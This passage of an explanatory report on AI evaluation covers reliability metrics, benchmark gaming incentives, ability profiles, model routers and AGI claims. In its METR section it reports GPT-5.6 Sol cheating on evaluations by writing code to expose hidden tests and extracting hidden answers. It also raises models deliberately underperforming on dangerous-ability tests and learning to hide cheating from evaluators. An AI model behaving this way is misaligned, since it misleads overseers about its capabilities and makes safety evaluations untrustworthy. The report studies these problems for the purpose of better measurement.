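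AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, and an accuracy score leaves out much of what makes them dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, predictability and robustness as separate qualities. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, and predictable if its users can tell when it is likely to fail. It is robust if it still performs well when the wording or the setting changes slightly.

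Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, and another has a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 70%. If they attempt every task five times, the first gets 70 tasks right all five times, and the second does so for only about 17. The first is much more useful to a company that wants to automate a fixed set of tasks, because the company can find out which 70 to hand over. A leaderboard that ranks agents by average accuracy gives the second agent's developer no reason to make it more consistent.

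A score can also leave out how a model gets its result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

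The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The choice also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

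No way of handling runs in which the model cheated gives the right answer, because these runs don't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as failures probably makes the horizon too short, and counting them as successes makes it too long. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also thinks the prompts in a harness and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models may come from the test.

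METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead judged Sol's capabilities from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

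The case shows how large an effect an uncounted quality can have, but it does not show that OpenAI neglected honesty to get a better score. Cheating lowers a model's result under METR's standard method, but a benchmark that checked only whether the final program passed its tests would reward it, as would training that used such a check.

### Staying under a limit

Developers sometimes benefit from a low score. If a rule applies only above a threshold score, a developer can stay below it and improve whatever the rule doesn't measure. The best-documented case concerns computer hardware, not AI models.

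In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so the restriction did not apply to it.

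A year later the government dropped the limit on links and based the rule on arithmetic speed, in total and relative to the area of the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than its leading chip of the time, the H100, but has faster memory:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
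| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

A language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training large models, but it is a good one for running them.

Nvidia complied with the law in both cases. The rule had largely worked if its purpose was to prevent the training of the largest models, but if it was meant to restrict powerful AI hardware in general, it had left out an important dimension and the H20 went against its purpose. The US government evidently came to see the rule as a limit on hardware in general, at least for a time. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the H20 now needed an export licence, as did other chips with the same memory bandwidth or link speed.

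Safety rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute create a similar incentive, and so does any test of dangerous abilities on which a developer or model could deliberately underperform.

### How strong is the incentive?

The premise that work on counted qualities does little for the others is the most doubtful of the four. In the ten-unit example, no benefit carries over from one quality to the other. Suppose instead that each unit of effort on the measured quality also adds a fraction of a point to the unmeasured one:

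| Points carried over per unit | Value at 5 and 5 | Value at 9 and 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −40% |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | −8% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 7.0 | +15% |

When half a point carries over, the developer who tries to raise the score also makes the better product. In this case, Holmstrom and Milgrom's C₁₂ would be a reason for a larger bonus.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted each model's score from its other results, and the predictions ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when they were at least five points apart. But this correlation doesn't show how much improving one ability improves others, since it would also appear in the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately to satisfy customers. In that world, the incentive to neglect an ability would be weak only if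 customers noticed that ability. Training experiments like the one with Arena data are better evidence because they change where effort goes and measure the effect on other abilities.

The developer's budget also grows. If the developer in the example goes from ten units of effort to twenty, and puts 18 into what the score measures and 2 into what it leaves out, the value rises from 5 to 6 while the score rises from 5 to 18. The model gets better for users even though the developer has neglected half of what they care about. A rapidly rising score can therefore reflect real progress, and gaming may only make that progress look larger than it is.

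Broad benchmarks make narrow training less rewarding. Gordienko and colleagues applied their rigging calculation to MMLU as well as BIG-Bench Hard. With 57 subjects and 22 older models, the median model would need to train on this many subjects to reach first place:

| Rule for combining subjects | Subjects needed | Share of all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 28% |
| Median | 23 | 40% |
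| Majority voting | 29 | 51% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 78% |

In practice, training on leaked questions may raise scores less than the calculation assumes and may damage other abilities, so a developer would often need to train on more subjects than calculated. Training on more subjects also costs more and is easier to detect.

Models near the top are a greater concern than the median model because they have less ground to make up. Three of the 22 models (14%) could have reached first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer, though the uncertainty is wide. On BIG-Bench Hard, with thousands of models, the share was about 1%. A score based on a short list of tests is easier to influence. In the Artificial Analysis index, 20 extra points on an evaluation with a weight of 15% add 3 points to the total, which is more than the single point by which Gemini 4 Carbon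 led that index.

Resistance to rigging is only one consideration in choosing a rule. HELM originally used the mean win rate, but in 2025 its newer leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which other models are included.

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them directly, but not from training on similar questions, which was enough to raise the win rate on ArenaHard. Secrecy also doesn't protect the answers if the model can reach them during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

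### Can a profile be gamed too?

A capability profile makes some gaming visible if it has a column for each quality the single score leaves out. In the ten-unit example, a buyer who sees 9 and 1 side by side can tell what the developer gave up. Listing the cost of each run would expose a score that took ten attempts. A profile also limits the damage, because an inflated coding score doesn't raise any other score.

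But a profile is still an incomplete list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to any goal that omits at least one attribute, however many it includes. A longer list can still reduce the loss. In the recommendation service example, with a floor of zero, the total is 10 if the service maximises one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Any attribute left out still falls to zero. These totals assume that the four attributes are equally important. In practice, the qualities left off the list are often the hardest to measure, and they may matter more than those on it.

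Each column in a profile is also a score that a developer can exploit. If a profile measures consistency by how often an agent repeats its answer, an agent that always gives the same wrong answer gets full marks. A column for cheating would reward models that hide their cheating better as well as models that cheat less. Similarly, if future models show much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it thinks evaluators can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

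A longer profile gives developers more results to choose from when they advertise. If ten equally good models take ten independent tests and chance decides the winner of each, each model has a 65% chance of coming first in at least one, and its developer can put that result in the headline. Developers could also use a different variant or harness for each test, producing a profile that no single system has. To prevent this, evaluators have to fix the list of tests in advance and use one version of the model under stated conditions throughout.

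Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to change the goal as circumstances change. They prove that if the goal always consists of the attributes that matter most at the moment, pursuing it for a short distance makes people better off, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. The designer has to update the list before the neglected attributes fall too far. For benchmarks, this means adding scores for whatever developers have begun to neglect, much as the US government added memory bandwidth after the H20. The neglect is hard to notice if the published results cover only the qualities already on the list. An evaluator could look for it by testing released models on something unannounced, although each new test would be a surprise only once.

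## Profiles that match a model's abilities to a task's demands

The entries in a capability profile are usually benchmark averages, which depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead use a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") to rate each question's demands on 18 scales. They estimate a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which its chance of success falls to one half. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is well below the demand.

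### Rating the questions

Each dimension has a rubric that describes demand levels from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability) to "5+", with three example tasks per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of broad fields. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have seen common questions in training. The other is volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten simple additions have more volume than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. METR's time horizon also uses human working time.

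A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Here are three levels from two of the rubrics:

| Level | Spatial and physical reasoning: sample task | Natural science: knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | copying text between documents without regard to layout | none |
| 3 | predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind | high school |
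| 5 | writing assembly instructions for a complex machine | graduate study or beyond |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was at least 0.75 on every rubric.

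### From answers to an ability

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the next step with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, and its knowledge of natural science. They keep only the questions on which no other demand exceeds the natural-science demand. A question rated 4 for natural science and 2 for logic stays in, and a question rated 4 for natural science and 5 for logic drops out. This leaves 3,785 questions. They then plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

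P(success) = σ(k(A − d))

In this formula, d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and A is the ability, the level at which the chance of success is 50%. Llama's A is 4.3, between undergraduate knowledge (level 4) and graduate knowledge (level 5). If k were 1, Llama's chance of success would be 91% at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. A model with an ability of 4.3 can therefore still fail many tasks at level 4.

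Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test repeated its 699 level-5 questions 500 times, this average would fall below 40%. Llama's ability score would remain 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of questions.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict success from a question's 19 numbers. They compared it with two programs that predict success from the question's text. One is a fine-tuned language model, and the other uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words).

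The figures below show how often each program predicted a higher chance of success on a question the model answered correctly than on one it didn't. Guessing would give 50%, and so would using a benchmark average as the prediction for every question.

| Source of the new questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
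| Tasks not used in training | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| Benchmarks not used in training | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities are also more accurate. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings exist, training the program for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

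The advantage varies greatly between models. On new benchmarks, predictions from the ratings scored 82.6% for GPT-4o, compared with 74.0% for the fine-tuned model. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the scores were 71.0% and 70.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so predictions based on the same questions would probably be less accurate about their failures.

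Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is close to the 2025 results for these two models on familiar tasks, 88.2% and 87.0%, which measure how well the program ranks questions. If the 88% figure uses the same measure, it doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were correct.

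These tests support the demand ratings more directly than the ability scores, because the program never uses the scores. They also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, which has the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six of the 19 numbers. The results were typically only 1 to 3 points worse.

### What benchmarks and training change

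The ratings also make it possible to check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. A good test of logical reasoning would include a wide range of demands on logic and few demands on anything else. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason are all meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other dimension. Four benchmarks on specialised subjects, including SciBench and the medical test MedCalcBench, do at least make high demands in their own fields.

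Few of the 20 benchmarks test social understanding or spatial reasoning. Three numbers (how unusual a question is, its volume and how hard its answer is to guess) predict success fairly well by themselves, so part of what benchmarks measure has little to do with the abilities named in their titles.

Differences in what benchmarks demand may also explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

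Zhou and colleagues used the profiles to compare the effects of model size and reasoning training. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people think, though this last result is based on only about 300 questions. In both model families that the study compared by size, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every dimension.

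Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Llama 3.1 405B answered 68.3% of all the questions correctly, and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 answered 69.8%. Across the study, however, large models such as Llama do better on knowledge, and reasoning models do better on logic. The two models also differ in their developers and in the rest of their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

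### The case for fixing the dimensions in advance

ADeLe's main advantage over factor analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index is that a model's ability scores depend only on its own answers. Llama's score of 4.3, for example, stays the same whichever other models take the test.

Each level also has a description, so anyone can look up what level 4 in natural science requires. A score of 145 on the Epoch index has meaning only in relation to other models and benchmarks. If an evaluator later adds harder questions, an older model will nearly always fail them, so its measured ability should hardly change.

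But the abilities still depend on which questions are in the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for selecting questions makes the results sensitive to which demands tend to occur together in the questions. If hard science questions also tend to need hard logic, the science curve partly measures logic. The profile is also limited to the 18 dimensions the researchers chose in advance. A weakness that none of the rubrics describes would lower the other scores without having a score of its own.

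### Problems with the ability scores

No question in the collection has a rating above level 5, so an ability of 7 or 8 is an extrapolation. That extrapolation depends on how often a strong model fails at questions well within its range. As with METR's time horizon, doing better on the easier questions can lower the result. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at level 3 and 80% of the time at level 5. An S-shaped curve through these points reaches 50% at level 8.4. If the model improves to 92% at level 3 but stays at 80% at level 5, the new curve reaches 50% at level 7.6. ADeLe's fitting procedure also assumes that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20, but this would barely change either estimate, because both curves are already below 1% there.

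This matters more as models improve. By 2026, at least one model had scored above 5 in every broad group of abilities. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the questions now rated "5+" into levels from 5 to 10.

The questions are also text only, and the models answer them without tools, so the profiles provide no evidence of how well a system operates a computer, interprets a photograph or recovers from an error halfway through a long job.

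Using a language model as the rater could be circular, since GPT-4o both rated the questions and was one of the 15 models tested. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, reply that the rater only applies rubrics that human experts wrote. This is a reasonable defence when people have checked the ratings, but their own results show that it may not hold for a new rubric. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities used at work and had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, apply them. On two rubrics, the models' scores correlated at 0.09 or less, so Prunty and colleagues dropped those rubrics. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

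ADeLe's rule for computing abilities also mishandles uneven profiles. For example, a model might have an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics and logic, and 1 in natural science. Because it lacks a fact about chemistry, it fails a question with a demand of 4 in formal science and 3 in natural science. The rule counts the failure against the model's formal-science score, because formal science is the highest demand. It leaves the question out of the natural-science curve, because another demand exceeds 3. The model therefore looks weaker in formal science than it is, and its weakness in natural science goes unrecorded, which can make its profile look more even than it should.

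The rule also ignores how many demands a question makes. A question at level 5 in logic alone and a question at level 5 on every dimension count equally towards the logic score, although the second is surely harder.

Prunty and colleagues avoid the selection rule by estimating all the abilities together. For each demand a question makes, they calculate a margin, which is the model's ability minus the demand. In the example the margins are 6 − 4 = 2 and 1 − 3 = −2. They combine the margins with a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest:

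combined margin = −(1/τ) · log(average of e^(−τ · margin))

With τ close to 0, the result is the plain average of the margins, so a surplus fully makes up for a deficit. As τ grows, the result approaches the lowest margin. If the model's chance of success is σ(combined margin), the example gives:

| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (τ near 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Intermediate (τ = 1) | −1.3 | 21% |
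| Lowest margin (very large τ) | −2 | 12% |

When the model fails, the program can now lower its estimate of either ability, and the model's results on other questions help determine which. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after simulating 20 artificial models with known abilities. On average, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84. However, the simulation used the same formula as the estimation, so it doesn't show that abilities combine this way in real tasks.

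Even with a better rule, comparing a model's abilities with each other is riskier than comparing two models on one ability, because level 4 in logic and level 4 in social understanding come from different rubrics. Zhou and colleagues intend the levels to match across scales. A group of ten people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer a level-1 question, a group of 100 should have the same chance for a level-2 question, and so on. But GPT-4o assigned the levels from written descriptions, not from data on how many people succeed. Prunty and colleagues explicitly do not assume that equal levels on their scales represent equal demands.

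### Matching AI systems to work

An employer could in principle rate a job with the same rubrics and compare the result with a model's profile. Prunty and colleagues considered this impractical for most jobs, because there are few collections of real work tasks to rate. They asked workers which abilities matter instead. Each of 410 employees in six areas of work, from warehousing to programming, chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they chose five abilities and divided 100 points among them. Prunty and colleagues then combined the average weights with the profiles of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI:

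suitability = (Σ wᵢ · θᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The θ values are the system's abilities and the w values are the weights. The formula is a weighted form of the power mean used in Fourati's measure, so p again controls how much one ability can compensate for another. Prunty and colleagues use p = 0, the geometric mean, by default.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four were close together, and their order changed mainly for social activities such as building rapport. Varying p over a wide range left an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise comparisons between systems unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only in administration, at the most compensatory setting.

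An employer choosing among these six systems would have learned little more from the profiles than from a single ranking, because workers gave similar weights to planning, memory and language in almost every activity, and one system was well ahead overall. The profiles are more useful for choosing which activities to try first. After accounting for each activity's importance to people's jobs, Prunty and colleagues ranked research, administration and data analysis highest.

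These scores can't show whether a system is good enough for an activity, because the workers rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Writing a safety manual and writing a birthday message might both depend mostly on language, but they require very different levels of language ability. The weights also reflect how people do the work, and a program may reach the same result in another way. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, but not to replace the pilot.

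### Choosing the cheapest adequate model

Matching can also happen automatically, one request at a time. A company that offers an AI product often has access to a dozen models with very different prices, and a router is a program that decides which of them answers each request. Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, describe a router that Microsoft uses in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A small language model reads the request and predicts how much it needs of four abilities (reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The router compares these needs with a stored profile of each model:

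shortfall = Σ wᵢ · max(0, needᵢ − abilityᵢ)

It then picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is below a set limit. Suppose a request needs 0.6 in reasoning and 0.5 in debugging, and a cheap model has 0.9 and 0.3. The model's average ability (0.6) is higher than the average need (0.55), but the formula counts only the deficit of 0.2 in debugging, not the surplus in reasoning. If both weights are 1 and the limit is 0.1, the request goes to another model. Raising the limit to 0.3 would let the cheap model take the request, which would save money but increase the risk of failure.

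Garg and colleagues tested the router on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with five models to choose from:

| Method | Tasks solved | Saving compared with always using Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | none |
| Always GPT-5.3 Codex | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Microsoft's previous router | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| HyDRA, strict limit | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| HyDRA, moderate limit | 74.0% | 54.1% |

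With the moderate limit, HyDRA nearly matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 at less than half the cost. But sending every task to GPT-5.3 Codex, with no router, would have done almost as well. HyDRA solved three more tasks and cost slightly more. A perfect router, which always chose a model that could solve the task if one existed, would have solved 86.2% of the tasks. So the models fail on different tasks, but HyDRA takes little advantage of this.

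In a comparison with other companies' routers on the same three models, no router was best at every price. Garg and colleagues also ran a two-week trial with close to a million users in each group. Errors per turn were 17.7% lower than with the previous system, and the cost per request was 2.3% lower. Total costs stayed about the same because people made more requests. The trial is good evidence that the new system works better as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of using four abilities.

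Garg and colleagues concede that reducing the four needs to one score would make little difference on SWE-bench, where nearly every task needs a similar mix of reasoning and coding. They expect several dimensions to help more when requests and models are more varied. The router also predicts some dimensions better than others. Its estimates of how much tool use a request needs agreed with human raters' judgements no better than chance.

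Many routers learn which model should answer which request, so engineers have to retrain them to add a model. HyDRA learns only what requests need, so an engineer can add a model by entering its profile and price in a file. In four months of use, Microsoft added six models and removed three without retraining the router. However, HyDRA's profiles are less stable than ADeLe's because it scales each ability between the weakest and strongest models available. Adding a model that is much better at debugging would lower the debugging scores of most of the others, even though those models had not changed.

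## Profiles that compare AI with people

AI systems can fail at things most people find easy and succeed at things most people find very hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while basic perception took a lot. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did well on complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, according to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time it is asked (Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 2026).

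Researchers call the unevenness of an AI system's abilities jaggedness. People's abilities are uneven too, so a system is jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern.

### The consultant experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

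Some of the consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and writing the marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the notes that changed how to read the spreadsheet, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

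The researchers picked the second problem because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such problems are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models may well solve it. The lasting result is that the consultants couldn't easily tell which tasks to give the AI, because how hard a task was for people was a poor guide to how hard it was for the AI.

### Three frameworks

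A profile that compares AI with people needs a list of human abilities, a reference level for each and a way to assign scores. Three recent frameworks differ in these choices.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their dimensions from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and turned the rest into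 ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

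The points within each domain are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people think, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 missed half of the induction points and the point for adapting. Neither model earned any points for memory storage, which a grader might test by asking what topic came up in yesterday's conversation.

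The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test, but it also means two graders can give the same model different total scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *AI Capability Indicators* in 2025. These have nine scales, including language, creativity, social interaction, vision and handling physical objects. Each runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI has largely solved, to level 5, which is full human equivalence. Experts judged from the available evidence that the systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Expert judgement can cover abilities that have no good benchmark, but with only five levels, a system can improve a lot without moving up.

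*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI directly with people. The framework uses ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

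An evaluator would first test a system on a broad set of secret, independently checked tasks. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms, reported with an estimate of the uncertainty.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
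| Dimensions | 10, from a theory of human test scores | 9, including physical abilities | 10, from several sciences of the mind |
| Top of the scale | mastery of every tested ability | full human equivalence | better than everyone in the sample |
| Source of the scores | graders applying task descriptions | experts judging the evidence | tests taken by both AI and people |
| Overall total | yes | no | no |

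The DeepMind method would give the clearest comparison, but it is also the most expensive, and the paper's example profiles describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google offered $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Google set a deadline of 16 April 2026 and promised results on 1 June. Even if the competition produces good tests, someone will still have to give them to a representative sample of people.

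### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure how uneven a profile is. They first express a model's result on each task as a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. The max and min clip the result to between −C and C. With C = 3, a model 50 standard deviations above the human average gets a 3, so one extreme strength can't dominate the index.

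The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks:

J = √((1/N) · Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²)

In this formula, z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. A J of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and the largest possible J is C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

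| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. That is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 ≈ 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks but improved more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

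Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration. The example also shows some problems that adding more tasks wouldn't necessarily fix.

The index doesn't record which tasks a model is good at. A model with the reverse of Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile, 1.99 on the puzzles and −1.02 in mathematics, would also have a J of 1.50. This matters for safety, one of the uses Morris and colleagues have in mind. They contrast a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is good at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safeguards. The two could have the same index but need quite different precautions.

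The results also depend on which people form the baseline. AIME contestants are strong mathematics students who qualified through earlier contests, while the people in the puzzle baseline aren't a group of experts. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults who solved one problem on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

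Even a model with perfect scores would have an uneven profile. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because people already do fairly well on the ARC puzzles. The index J would then be 0.47. As models approach full marks on both tests, J increasingly reflects properties of the tests rather than of the models.

Morris and colleagues suggest that jaggedness might predict how an AI system affects jobs and how dangerous it is. Very jagged systems may complement human workers, who would do whatever the AI does badly, while smooth systems may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough to replace people all at once. A jagged system might be dangerous because it has great skill without common sense, or less dangerous because it can't carry out a long plan alone. These are hypotheses, and testing them would probably require the whole profile.

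### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, objected that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two of them. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argues that good results on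 particular benchmarks don't show general ability.

Test results make the case for Astra stronger than Huang's unsupported claim. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3's games. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The AGI Society accepts these results as evidence on several of the dimensions that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, but adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the others.

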